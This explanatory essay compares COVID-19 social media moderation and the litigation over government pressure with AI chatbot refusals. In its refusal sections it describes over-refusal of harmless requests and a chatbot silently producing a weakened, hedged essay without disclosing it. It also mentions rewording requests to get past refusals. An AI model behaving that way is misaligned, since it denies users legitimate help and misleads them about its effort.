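# How the backlash against COVID-19 content moderation shaped political reactions to AI refusals

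## Pandemic content moderation and AI refusals explained

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed or restricted many millions of posts about the virus and its vaccines, sometimes under pressure from US officials. Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made, but the claim soon returned to serious debate. Many US politicians now make the COVID-19 comparison, arguing that AI companies repeat this moderation when their chatbots decline requests, and that limits on AI outputs deserve the same judgement.

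Content moderation is a platform's decision to remove, demote, label or leave up what its users post. A refusal occurs when an AI model declines all or part of a user's request. For example, someone might have written on Facebook in March 2021 that the COVID-19 virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first identified the disease, and might today ask a chatbot for an essay arguing the same. The companies' own pages show fairly exactly what could have happened to the post, but the chatbot's response depends on systems that most users never see.

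### The platforms' rules and when they ended

Facebook, whose parent company became Meta in late 2021, wrote the most detailed rules. Before the pandemic, it removed a false health claim only when a local partner warned that a particular post could lead to physical harm. On 28 January 2020, it began removing whole categories of claims worldwide, as Meta (2022) later described in a request for advice to its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its decisions. Facebook removed a claim if there was a public health emergency and health authorities such as the World Health Organization said the claim was false and could directly contribute to imminent physical harm.

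Facebook's early removals covered claims such as that drinking bleach cures COVID-19. It added debunked claims about vaccines in December 2020 and expanded the list again on 8 February 2021. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a company announcement with later updates, gave examples of the newly banned claims: that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured", that vaccines did not work, that catching the disease was safer than vaccination, and that vaccines were toxic or caused autism. On 26 May 2021, after 107 days, Facebook lifted its ban on the man-made claim, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19".

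The ban had always been a poor fit for the company's own test of imminent physical harm. Someone who believes in a false cure may poison himself, and someone who believes that vaccines do nothing may go without one, but it is much harder to name such a harm from a belief about where the virus came from. Internal emails in *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a staff report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority, attribute the ban partly to pressure from the Biden administration.

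Read literally, the rule covered only posts about a manufactured virus, not posts suggesting that a natural virus, such as one researchers had collected from bats, had escaped from a laboratory. But Facebook staff called the banned claim the "Wuhan lab leak theory" in those emails, and Axios' *Resurgence of "conspiracy theories" humbles misinformation police* (2021) also described a ban on "lab leak" posts. So the March 2021 post was probably at risk whichever version its author had in mind, and the author could not have told from the published rule whether it was allowed.

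Twitter expanded its rules gradually. In March 2020 it widened its guidance to cover posts that contradicted public health authorities, and on 11 May it announced warning labels for potentially harmful posts, as Michigan Public (2020) reported. It added a rule on vaccines on 16 December 2020. From March 2021 it counted strikes against each account. The first strike brought no penalty, and Fortune (2021) reported that five led to permanent suspension. Twitter had already banned the financial blog Zero Hedge in 2020 over an article linking a doctor at the Wuhan Institute of Virology to the outbreak. Axios noted that it later reinstated the account.

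YouTube mostly judged videos by whether they contradicted health authorities. For that reason, KFF Health News reported, it removed a recording of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and a panel of scientists discussing lockdowns and masks for children on 18 March 2021. That September it tightened its vaccine rule but still allowed personal testimony and debate about vaccine policy. It did not ban the claim that the virus was man-made. A spokesperson said in May 2021 that videos making this claim broke no rule because there was no consensus on the virus's origins. The person who wrote the Facebook post could therefore have said the same thing on YouTube that month.

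Twitter, Meta and YouTube dropped their COVID-19 rules at different times. Twitter stopped enforcing its policy on 23 November 2022, weeks after Elon Musk bought the company. It changed a web page but made no announcement, and users began to remark on the change five days later (Poynter, 2022). Meta ended its rules in most of the world on 16 June 2023, after the World Health Organization had lifted the global emergency. It kept them only in countries that still had their own emergency declaration, according to an update to *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies* (Clegg, 2022). In August 2023, YouTube grouped dozens of medical rules into three categories: prevention, treatment and denial (YouTube, 2023). It retired the last of its standalone COVID-19 policies by December 2024, according to a letter from its owner, Google, to the chairman of the House Judiciary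 Committee (Deseret News, 2025). In the letter, Google also offered people whose accounts it had terminated under the abandoned rules a way to return.

Medical moderation continues. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* still prohibits videos from claiming that an approved vaccine causes infertility or alters a person's genes.

### Removal, demotion and labels

The House Judiciary Committee uses the word "censorship" for both removing posts and reducing their reach, though the two actions would have had quite different effects on the March 2021 post.

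When a platform removes a post, no one can see it. The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, its April 2023 response to a request from Meta, reports that Meta removed 27 million pieces of content from Facebook and Instagram between March 2020 and July 2022. Automated classifiers in 19 languages did much of the searching, and human moderators followed internal guidelines. By then, the rules exempted jokes, political opinions, named personal experiences and open questions. A user could ask "Do vaccines cause autism?" but could not assert that they do. If the same exemption applied in early 2021, a post asking "Did it leak from a lab?" was less likely to be removed than one stating "It leaked from a lab."

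Demotion leaves a post up but makes it harder to come across. Facebook orders each person's feed by a score that estimates how much each item will interest that person, and demotion lowers the score. The loss of views varies, because a follower who regularly reads everything from a page may still see a demoted post near the top, while a casual acquaintance of the author may never scroll far enough to see it. Facebook also demoted posts that broke no rule. Meta's list of vaccine content to demote included shocking stories that might be true, because health experts feared that they would put people off vaccination. Posts waiting for review by a fact-checker could also be demoted, and Meta told the Board that fact-checkers never reached the overwhelming majority of posts in that queue. From March 2021, Facebook (2021) also reduced the distribution of content from users who had broken its COVID-19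 rules before.

Labels add a notice or warning to a post. When an outside fact-checker rated a post false or altered, Facebook demoted it and covered it with a screen that readers had to click away. Posts with milder ratings got a smaller notice. The screens' effect is uncertain. Rosen reported in April 2020 that 95% of the time people who saw a warning did not view the post, but in a 90-day period in late 2022, 10% of Facebook users and 43% of Instagram users uncovered the screened posts. Meta also attached neutral labels, with a link to official information, to posts that its software recognised as about COVID-19, whether true or false. It stopped after an experiment in which showing fewer of these labels, or none, made no statistically significant difference to the amount of misinformation.

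Facebook could still restrict posts about a laboratory origin after its reversal of 26 May 2021. Its internal emails describe a move from "remove" to "reduce & inform". A post that a fact-checker had rated false could stay up, but with a label and a smaller audience.

### How a refusal comes about

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. This first stage of training gives the developer little control over which requests the model will decline. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, distinguish safeguards that developers build into the model from separate filters they put around it. Instructions from the company that runs the chatbot can also cause refusals.

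The built-in safeguards come from a further round of training. In a common version, the developer collects requests, has the model produce several answers to each, and has people or another AI model grade the answers against written guidelines. The training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. If the guidelines define refusal as a good answer to a request for a nerve agent recipe, refusals score well, and the model becomes more likely to refuse that request and similar ones.

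Much of the trouble with AI refusals starts when harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Facebook's moderators worked from a list of claims, but a trained model learns a tendency to refuse from examples, and that tendency extends to similar requests. A student writing about the history of laboratory accidents, for instance, uses many of the same words as a person who wants to cause one. Refusing the student when the developer's policy would allow an answer is an over-refusal.

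Operator instructions are simpler. The operator is whoever offers the chatbot to the public, either the developer or a business that pays to use the model. It can place directions such as "do not discuss medical topics" before the user's first message, usually where the user cannot see them. Two products that use the same model can therefore treat the laboratory essay differently. An operator can change its instructions in an afternoon, while changing what a model has learned in training takes longer.

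A filter is a separate program that scores the request, the answer or both, and blocks whatever exceeds a threshold in a forbidden category. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers one to other developers, and Dai and colleagues tested it separately from OpenAI's chat models. A filter may cut off a model that was writing a good essay.

Even without a rule, a model may describe the lab-leak theory as debunked because it learned about the virus mainly from articles from 2020 and early 2021 that did so. To the user, this looks much like a policy. The wording of the answer is poor evidence of which cause was responsible, since a model's explanation for a refusal is also generated text and may not match the actual cause.

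### Opinions, disputed facts and dangerous capabilities

The risks a developer takes by refusing or by answering depend heavily on the type of request, and the laboratory story provides an example of each.

A user who asks whether the Chinese government deserves condemnation for its conduct in early 2020 is asking for an opinion. A model that sets out each side's arguments without taking a side withholds very little. The complaint that matters is about whether the model gives matched requests from opposing political sides the same quality of help. A chatbot that will write a polemic against one government but answers evasively about another has a problem, even if each answer looks defensible alone.

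The essay arguing that the virus leaked from a laboratory concerns a disputed fact. Refusing to write it on grounds of falsehood requires someone at the company, or an authority the company trusts, to have decided that the question is settled. That judgement can go out of date, and Facebook's did within four months. The COVID-19 comparison is strongest for refusals of this type, but an essay written on request is an exercise in advocacy, so a developer can allow it without vouching for the conclusion, much as a debating coach can.

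If a user asks an AI model how to alter a bat coronavirus so that it infects human cells more easily, a correct answer is dangerous because it gives the user the ability to do harm. Meta also justified its pandemic rules by appealing to physical harm, so defenders of the comparison can fairly say that "safety" was the reason given both times. But Meta's rules were meant to stop people from believing false claims and acting on them, so the case for removing a claim largely collapsed if it turned out to be true. No later discovery about the facts would show that refusing to provide a working recipe had been a mistake in the way the lab-leak ban was. The worry about overly broad rules still applies to AI refusals. A developer can restrict so much that virologists and students cannot get ordinary help, just as Facebook demoted vaccine stories that may have been true.

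### A removed post and a refused request

When Facebook removed a post, it took down something a person had already written and shared with others, whereas an AI refusal withholds help with a text that does not yet exist. The user who wanted the laboratory essay can still write it and publish it anywhere. The difference is smaller for people who use chatbots to find information, because for them a refusal resembles a missing search result. Dai and colleagues take this view when they call the moderation of language models a gatekeeper that can limit access to information and shape public discussion.

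Content moderation and AI refusals are also visible to different people. Facebook notified people who had liked, shared or commented on a removed post, YouTube emails the uploader, and every reader sees a label. Demotion was hidden, because an author could not easily tell it from a lack of interest. Only the person who asked sees an outright refusal. A chatbot can also do something closer to demotion by writing a weak or heavily qualified version of the laboratory essay without saying that it has held back.

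AI refusals as a whole are harder for outsiders to examine. By 2022 Meta publicly listed the 80 COVID-19 claims it removed, so critics could object to specific ones. An AI developer can publish its safety policy, but it cannot list everything its model will refuse because it does not fully know. Dai and colleagues repeatedly sent models encyclopedia passages on 421 social topics, recorded the refusals, and detected changes that no company had announced.

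Users could appeal the platforms' moderation decisions, but the process was weak. Facebook users could object to a removal, and Meta reviewed some of these complaints when it had the staff. It restored 1.3 million of the 27 million removed items, about 5%. This figure doesn't measure the error rate, because many users presumably never appealed and Meta did not assess every appeal. Users with ordinary profiles could contest a fact-checker's label only by email. Very few cases reached the Oversight Board. In January 2021, the board overturned the removal of a French post that called a drug combination including hydroxychloroquine a cure for COVID-19. Meta restored the post but kept its general approach.

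Chatbot users generally have no comparable procedure for a single refusal. They can mark the answer as bad, which may influence later training, but asking again is quicker. Rewording the request, or explaining that the essay is for a debating class, sometimes gets a different result. An ordinary refusal does not usually count against the user's account, whereas five strikes on Twitter ended an account. Because wording matters, refusals are also inconsistent, and two people with the same purpose can get different results if one phrases the request more skilfully.

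Leaving is easier too, at least for someone who chose the chatbot. The person who wrote the laboratory post could move to another platform in 2021, but the readers he posted for stayed behind. Someone whose request is refused can paste it into a competitor's chatbot within a minute and lose nothing. He can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine without an operator's instructions or filters. Users have less choice if the leading developers all train their models to decline the same things, or if the model is built into a search engine or an employer's software, where users did not pick the model and may not know which one it is.

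## How COVID-19 moderation became a censorship case

The First Amendment restricts the government but leaves private companies free to carry or refuse what they like. So when Facebook removed a post about a laboratory leak in March 2021, its author had no constitutional complaint unless officials had forced Facebook to take it down. Two Republican attorneys general made that accusation in court in 2022, and House Republicans then spent two years collecting company emails to support it.

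### What the White House asked for in 2021

Much of the published evidence comes from the House Judiciary Committee's Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government. Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, chaired both the committee and the subcommittee. They obtained tens of thousands of documents by subpoena and, in the process, threatened to hold Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in contempt of Congress. The committee's staff report of 1 May 2024 reads like a prosecution brief, but it reproduces much of the correspondence, including passages that weaken its case.

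The clearest sequence of events began on 2 March 2021, when Andy Slavitt, the White House's senior adviser on the pandemic, emailed Amazon to complain of "propaganda and misinformation" in its bookshop. White House staff had searched the shop for "vaccines" and disliked the results. Slavitt added that a warning panel from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, would not be a great solution. On 9 March, the day of a call with the White House, Amazon put 43 products into a new "Do Not Promote" category. While building that category, Amazon staff got permission to use one meant for extremist books.

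Amazon employees wrote at the time that the impetus for the policy was "criticism from the Biden Administration". Amazon's vice-president for public policy later testified that the company had been considering such a policy for about a month, that the books team favoured it, and that his own staff had asked for a decision before the call. The White House therefore certainly hurried the policy along, but may not have originated it. Amazon's talking points for the call suggest that the company still did not know whether officials wanted books removed or just ranked lower.

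Facebook got more attention from the White House and resisted more. In mid-March Rob Flaherty, the White House's director of digital strategy, emailed the company with the subject line "You are hiding the ball". Slavitt then wrote that the White House had been "considering our options on what to do about it". In April the two men objected to a video in which the television host Tucker Carlson questioned the vaccines. Facebook declined to remove the video because it broke no rule. But the company had already given it a seven-day, 50% demotion while it waited for a fact-checker, and kept demoting it even though no fact-checker ever reviewed it.

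Four days later Slavitt spent an hour on the phone with Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, about a meme that showed the actor Leonardo DiCaprio and compared the vaccines to asbestos. Clegg told colleagues that Slavitt was "outraged" to find it still up. Clegg had replied that removing it would be "a significant incursion into traditional boundaries of free expression". Facebook left the meme alone, and staff noted that it was a joke and "arguably true". They nevertheless drafted a memo asking Zuckerberg whether to demote such posts by 25%, as planned, demote them by 50% or more, or remove them.

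The dispute became public in July. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory on health misinformation on 15 July, and the next day President Biden said that platforms like Facebook were "killing people". He softened the remark three days later. On 21 July Facebook staff circulated a memo comparing what the company removed with what they believed the White House wanted removed, which included jokes about the vaccines, negative opinions of them and true information about side effects. This was the staff's interpretation, not an instruction from officials, and the content policy team advised against going that far. Clegg agreed, writing that he could not see Zuckerberg accepting it "in a million years".

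A day later Clegg was looking for a way to compromise. He wrote that the company had "bigger fish" to fry with the administration and that holding its position would mean growing acrimony. By 2 August Facebook's leaders had asked for more aggressive options, and an employee explained that the request came from "the continued criticism of our approach from the US administration". Facebook adopted new measures that month, aimed largely at the "disinformation dozen", twelve people whom a British campaign group blamed for most of the anti-vaccine content on the platform. Facebook did not believe the claim, and calculated that the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content.

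The evidence about YouTube is weaker. From April, Flaherty asked repeatedly about "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking a rule without doing so. In July he forwarded a journalist's complaint about recommended videos, one of which showed a senator asking questions at a congressional hearing. YouTube answered that the videos broke no rule. On 21 September it offered to show him a stricter vaccine policy and invited his feedback. He replied eight days later that it seemed "like a great step", and they arranged to meet on 1 October, but YouTube had announced the policy by then. Nothing in the exchange suggests he changed it. YouTube's staff did want to please him, though, and had written in April that the company hoped to work closely with the administration "on multiple policy fronts".

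### Persuasion and coercion in law

Lawyers call informal pressure of this kind jawboning, and much of it is legal. Officials may criticise a company as harshly as they like, in public or in private, but they may not use government power to punish speech or threaten an intermediary into suppressing it. The Supreme Court established the rule against such threats in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), after a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Court reaffirmed the rule in May 2024 in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, in which a New York regulator had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its infractions if it stopped doing business with the gun-rights group.

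An official can coerce without giving an order. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), drew on *Vullo* for three considerations in judging whether officials had coerced a company: how much authority the official has, what the official said, and how the company reacted. A CDC scientist who tells YouTube that a video misreports a vaccine trial is trying to persuade. If a White House aide makes the same complaint and mentions that the president favours tougher antitrust enforcement, the company has reason to wonder whether the second remark is a threat.

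A more recent example is less ambiguous. DiResta (2025) describes in *Speech, Coercion, and the Myth of the Censorship Regime* how Brendan Carr, the chairman of the federal agency that licenses broadcasters, reacted in September 2025 to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Carr publicly hinted at revoking licences, a threat he had the power to carry out, and said "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". The network ABC suspended Kimmel within hours.

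Some courts also recognise that government can be responsible for a company's decision without making a threat. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the COVID-19 case, held that officials are responsible for a private decision if they "significantly encouraged" it, which means exercising active, meaningful control over how the company decides. That test would cover far more of the 2021 emails, which contain a lot of nagging but few references to consequences. The Supreme Court has not said whether the Fifth Circuit stated the test correctly.

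### Why the Supreme Court ruled on standing

Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies on 5 May 2022, in the case then called *Missouri v. Biden*. Five individuals joined them that August. Jay Bhattacharya, Martin Kulldorff and Aaron Kheriaty were doctors who had questioned lockdowns or mandates. Jim Hoft owns a news website, and Jill Hines is a Louisiana activist against mask and vaccine mandates. The plaintiffs asked for an injunction, a court order requiring the officials to stop.

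On 4 July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty issued a very broad injunction that barred officials at several agencies even from "urging" platforms to take down lawful posts. The Fifth Circuit threw out nine of its ten prohibitions, by DiResta's count, and rewrote the remaining one to forbid only coercion and significant encouragement. It agreed that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably both coerced and significantly encouraged the platforms. It found that the CDC and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had dealt with platforms over election claims, had probably encouraged them but not coerced them.

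The Supreme Court reversed on 26 June 2024, by six votes to three, without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The platforms had restricted the posts, but the plaintiffs had sued the government to stop future pressure. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that they therefore had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of a defendant's actions, and that past events mattered only as evidence of that risk.

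That past evidence had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on it. Kulldorff complained about restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn but pointed to White House messages to Facebook, and the record contained no sign that the White House had ever contacted LinkedIn. Hines came closest, since Facebook had deleted one of her groups in July 2021, at the height of the pressure. But Facebook had begun reducing the reach of her pages in October 2020, before Biden took office, so Barrett could not tell which later restrictions it would have imposed anyway.

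Hines also sued late. Barrett wrote that by August 2022 official messages about COVID-19 posts had "slowed to a trickle", so predicting new pressure was guesswork. The plaintiffs argued that Facebook was still enforcing rules it had adopted under pressure. Barrett replied that this might be true, but that an order against officials would not help because Facebook would be free to keep those rules.

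Alito thought this asked far too much. He argued that Hines needed to show only that pressure on Facebook would predictably lead to restrictions on people like her, and that the Court had accepted a similar inference in 2019, when New York challenged a citizenship question on the census. He called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional" and warned that a sophisticated campaign of coercion might now escape review. Sperry (2024) reached much the same conclusion in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, writing that "challenging backdoor censorship just got a lot harder." The objection has force because users rarely learn about private pressure until it is over, and under the majority's reasoning an injunction is hard to get by then. Barrett noted that past injuries would have been central if the plaintiffs had sought compensation, but federal law gives people few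 ways to collect damages from federal officials for violating their freedom of speech.

Part of the problem was the lower courts' handling of the facts. Barrett wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous". One was that the White House had sent Twitter a stream of censorship requests, but the cited exchange concerned an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter. According to DiResta, Doughty also treated a furious, profane email from Flaherty to Facebook as a threat about moderation, when Flaherty was complaining about a technical fault on the president's Instagram account. The House Judiciary Committee's own report confirms the Instagram explanation.

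### Two letters and an executive order

Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan on 26 August 2024, two months after the ruling. He said that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed his teams for months to censor some COVID-19 content, including humour and satire, and had expressed frustration when the company disagreed. He called the pressure wrong and said he regretted not speaking out more. He also wrote that the decisions had been Meta's own, including changes to enforcement made after the pressure, so people on both sides could quote him.

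The letter deserves some skepticism because its recipient had threatened to hold Zuckerberg in contempt, and Zuckerberg sent it ten weeks before a presidential election. But he had said something similar when he had less to gain. In June 2021, after staff explained how Facebook had come to ban the claim that the virus was man-made, Zuckerberg replied privately that the company often regrets compromising its standards under pressure from an administration "in either direction".

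Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14149, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship", on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The parties to the Missouri case later copied its main passages into their *Consent Decree* in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana. Trump declared in the order that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights", often through "substantial coercive pressure" on social media companies. He told the attorney general to investigate the previous four years and recommend remedies. That period leaves out 2020, when Trump was president and the platforms wrote their first COVID-19 rules. Each of the three doctors in the Missouri case was first restricted that year.

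With the order, the president endorsed the accusation against the government, which was still the defendant in the case. Two of the plaintiffs also took government jobs and withdrew from the case. Bhattacharya became director of the National Institutes of Health, and Kulldorff took a post in the health department.

Google's letter followed on 23 September 2025. In the passages that DiResta quotes, the company told Jordan that Biden officials had pressed it about content that "did not violate its policies", and called this "unacceptable and wrong". Google also said it had "continued to develop and enforce its policies independently". Jordan presented the letter as vindication. DiResta reads it as evidence against him, since a company that kept its independence and suffered no retaliation is a poor example of coercion. She has a stake in the argument because she used to work at the Stanford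 Internet Observatory, a research group that the plaintiffs accused of helping the government censor people. Google also had reasons to give this account, since it wrote under subpoena and admitting that it had given in to one administration would have embarrassed it under any other.

### Did the officials coerce the companies?

Defenders of the Biden officials are correct that nobody showed causation for the plaintiffs' own posts, which were the Court's concern, but their argument is much less convincing for company policy. Amazon and Facebook employees recorded their reasons as they changed their rules, and they named the administration. In August 2021, according to messages that Alito cites in *Murthy*, Facebook increased demotion of posts that fact-checkers rated "Partly False" or "Missing Context" and stopped recommending pages linked to accounts it had removed for COVID-19 misinformation.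 DiResta sees "scarce evidence of the companies capitulating" in the litigation record, but the Amazon and Facebook emails in the committee's report are such evidence.

The lab-leak ban is a harder case. Facebook announced it on 8 February 2021, which Barrett described as before White House officials began communicating with the company. But a Facebook briefing from March mentions a year of conversations with Biden's campaign, transition team and administration, and a June email to Zuckerberg attributed the ban to public pressure and "tense conversations with the new Administration". Yet the committee's staff call the ban pre-emptive and write that the White House cared mainly about vaccines. Zuckerberg later described the pressure over the lab leak as part of a "generic" demand to do more. Facebook seems to have guessed wrongly about what would satisfy the officials. Vague pressure can harm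 speech more than a specific request, because a nervous company will remove things that nobody asked it to remove.

As evidence of threats, Alito relies on Slavitt's remark about "options" and on public statements. In May 2021 the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and in the same answer mentioned Biden's support for a "robust anti-trust program". In July the White House communications director said that officials were reviewing Section 230, the law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. Facebook also needed the administration's help in a dispute with the European Union over moving personal data across the Atlantic, and the committee's staff link Clegg's phrase "bigger fish" to that dispute.

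The government's lawyers called the references to consequences "fleeting and general". None of the published messages offers a deal as explicit as the one alleged in *Vullo*, and Alito conceded that the officials had been subtler. YouTube employees told the committee that they had not felt threatened. One former policy manager testified about an email from Flaherty, "I did not take that as a threat". Amazon's staff wrote that they hoped to earn "goodwill at the White House", a common lobbying aim, and a company that changes a policy to gain goodwill is not necessarily acting out of fear. Clegg's emails suggest fear more strongly, though he too was writing about a relationship he wanted to repair. The case for coercion is therefore reasonable for Facebook and weak for YouTube. For Amazon, it rests almost entirely on how quickly the company responded.

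Companies often refused officials' requests, as the Carlson video and the DiCaprio meme show. But they often demoted posts that they refused to remove, so the officials got part of what they wanted. Some of the affected speech was true. On 21 March 2021 Facebook told the White House that it would reduce the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination without containing "actionable misinformation", which it called "often-true content". Flaherty did not object, and in his next email he asked what the company was doing about "skepticism".

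Health officials still need to be able to talk to platforms, and most of what the CDC did looks like ordinary advice. Facebook asked the agency in early 2020 for reliable information to post, and the platforms often asked it to check specific claims. Barrett noted that Facebook had updated its list of removable claims with the CDC's help, and that the examples did not suggest the agency had demanded this. A rule against all such contact would leave platforms to judge claims about vaccine safety without help from the people who hold much of the data.

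### What the 2026 consent decree covers

The parties settled *Missouri v. Biden* on 23 March 2026 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce like an order. Judge Doughty signed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. For ten years, the decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening a social media company with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make it remove or demote protected speech. They also may not unilaterally direct or veto a company's moderation decisions. They may still give companies information to use as they wish, and say publicly that a post is wrong, provided they attach no threat.

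The three do not include the White House, although its staff wrote the harshest emails of 2021. They also do not include the FBI, which the Fifth Circuit thought had probably coerced the platforms.

The decree covers only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. It protects only posts by the remaining plaintiffs, who are Hines, Kheriaty, Hoft, and the agencies and officials of Missouri and Louisiana acting in their official capacities. If the CDC threatened YouTube over a video by a doctor who was not a plaintiff, that doctor could not invoke the decree and would have to bring a new First Amendment case, with all the difficulties Hines faced.

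The decree's list does not include AI models either. The states sued six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the settlement kept to the original subject of their suit. If the Surgeon General threatened an AI company over its chatbot's answers about vaccines, the First Amendment would apply but the decree would not. The parties agreed in a statement of principles that modern technology does not change the government's duties under the First Amendment, but the court can enforce only the specific prohibitions and a duty to notify the agencies' staff.

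Enforcement is mild even where the decree applies. A plaintiff must first report a violation to the agency and give it at least fifteen business days to correct the problem. After that, the judge can order officials to withdraw an offending statement and declare it void, but the decree provides no fines or compensation.

The parties also agreed that the settlement was not an admission on any question of law or fact, except where its text explicitly said so. The politicians who announced it were less careful. Eric Schmitt, who had filed the suit as Missouri's attorney general and was now a US senator, headlined his statement "Settlement Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech" (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026)). The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech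 in Louisiana!* describes a ban on "the federal government" as a whole and quotes the phrase "blatantly unconstitutional" from Alito's dissent in a ruling that Louisiana lost.

A settlement is weak evidence about the facts when both sides want the same outcome. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, told The Daily Signal that the pressure on platforms was "one of the most egregious acts of corruption by the Biden administration". Government lawyers who answered to that White House were unlikely to defend the officials of 2021. The decree may still be useful, though. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the *Washington Post*'s editorial board praised it as an example that future litigants can cite against the government.

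The Justice Department settled a second case two months later. Alex Berenson, a former *New York Times* reporter whom Twitter had banned in August 2021 over his posts about the vaccines, had sued Biden and others for allegedly inducing the company to silence him. The Justice Department (2026) announced the agreement in May without disclosing its terms. A senior official, Stanley Woodward, accused the Biden administration of "blatant viewpoint discrimination", meaning that it had suppressed speech because of the opinion expressed, though the headline of the same press release refers to "alleged" coercion. The settlement ended the case before the federal appeals court in New York could rule on Berenson's claim.

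## How the censorship charge was extended from social media to AI

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, began comparing limits on AI with social media moderation within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. On 2 December he tweeted that the censorship pressure on social media "pales in comparison" to what AI would face. The next day he wrote that AI regulation, AI ethics, AI safety and AI censorship were "the same thing". On 4 December he called search and social media "the opening skirmishes" and AI "the big one". The blog Chicago Boyz collected all three tweets.

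These were predictions, made before the White House announced its first voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023 and before President Biden signed his main executive order on AI that October. The accusation is therefore older than most of the conduct that Republicans later cited as evidence for it. Andreessen was also complaining about "the last decade" of social media, not the pandemic in particular. He had money at stake too, which gives him a motive but doesn't make him wrong. Global Nerdy's *Marc Andreessen’s bad AI take* quotes an article in The Intercept that says concerns about bias and harm are "bad for business" for people who stand to profit from AI.

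Andreessen made the argument in an essay of almost 7,000 words in June 2023. *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) reports that he accused "partisan social engineers" of trying to impose their views on a technology that would become "the control layer for everything in the world". He thought governments and activists had already done this to social media. He accepted that every platform must restrict some speech, such as incitement to violence, but argued that rules against even "egregiously terrible" content inevitably lead to demands for more rules.

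Facebook's pandemic rules partly support Andreessen's slippery-slope argument, since within about a year they expanded from false cures to a claim about the virus's origin. But the company later dropped most of them, which shows that restrictions can also be loosened. Andreessen's essay was weaker on AI itself, and Gordon notes that he gave no specific example of AI censorship that had gone too far. Developers also had their own reasons for setting limits. Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, after it began producing racist language, and by June 2023 OpenAI was blocking hateful, violent and adult requests to ChatGPT.

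### Federal grants for moderation tools

House Republicans first directed the censorship charge at a different kind of AI from the chatbots that refuse requests. In February 2024, the Select Subcommittee published an interim report on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of America's university research. The report's main accusation, quoted in Townhall (2024), was that taxpayers were funding "censorship and propaganda tools" for governments and large technology companies.

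Most of the money came from a programme called Track F. Katelynn Richardson, a reporter for the Daily Caller News Foundation, described it to the subcommittee on 6 February, in the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024). The NSF gave 12 research teams $750,000 each in September 2021, and six of them received a second, larger round of funding. A Wisconsin team was building a dashboard to help journalists find and correct misinformation, with "vaccine hesitancy" among its special interests. The company Meedan was developing software to scan millions of posts for misinformation aimed at racial groups. The University of Michigan's WiseDex tool would help platforms apply their misinformation rules.

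Some of the researchers described their work in terms that hurt their case. In notes for its pitch to the NSF, the Michigan team offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed tools for groups it considered especially vulnerable to misinformation, including military veterans and older adults. Richardson also said that the NSF had responded to her questions by devising a media strategy stressing the "pro-democracy" nature of the projects, and had privately considered taking videos about them off YouTube.

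This evidence shows that a federal agency paid for moderation tools and was nervous about publicity, but not that anyone used the tools to suppress lawful speech at the government's request. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, pressed the point with Lee Fang, an independent journalist whom the Republicans had invited. Fang said only that "the potential is there", and that it would be censorship if there were evidence that officials had used the contracts to censor Americans. Issa replied, "Well, clearly, clearly there was", but gave no example.

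The grants funded tools related to the classifiers that Meta had used to find COVID-19 posts, and had nothing to do with chatbots declining requests. Critics worried that better software would let officials and platforms find posts faster. In early 2024 even this argument had a limited following among Republicans. NewsBusters, a conservative media-monitoring site, complained that only one Republican at another House hearing, held at the same time, had asked an NSF official about the grants.

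### From the lab leak to ChatGPT

Jim Jordan opened the 6 February hearing by tracing the censorship charge from Twitter to Facebook, YouTube and then Amazon, about which he had just released emails. He said artificial intelligence came next, because it could censor "in real time and at scale".

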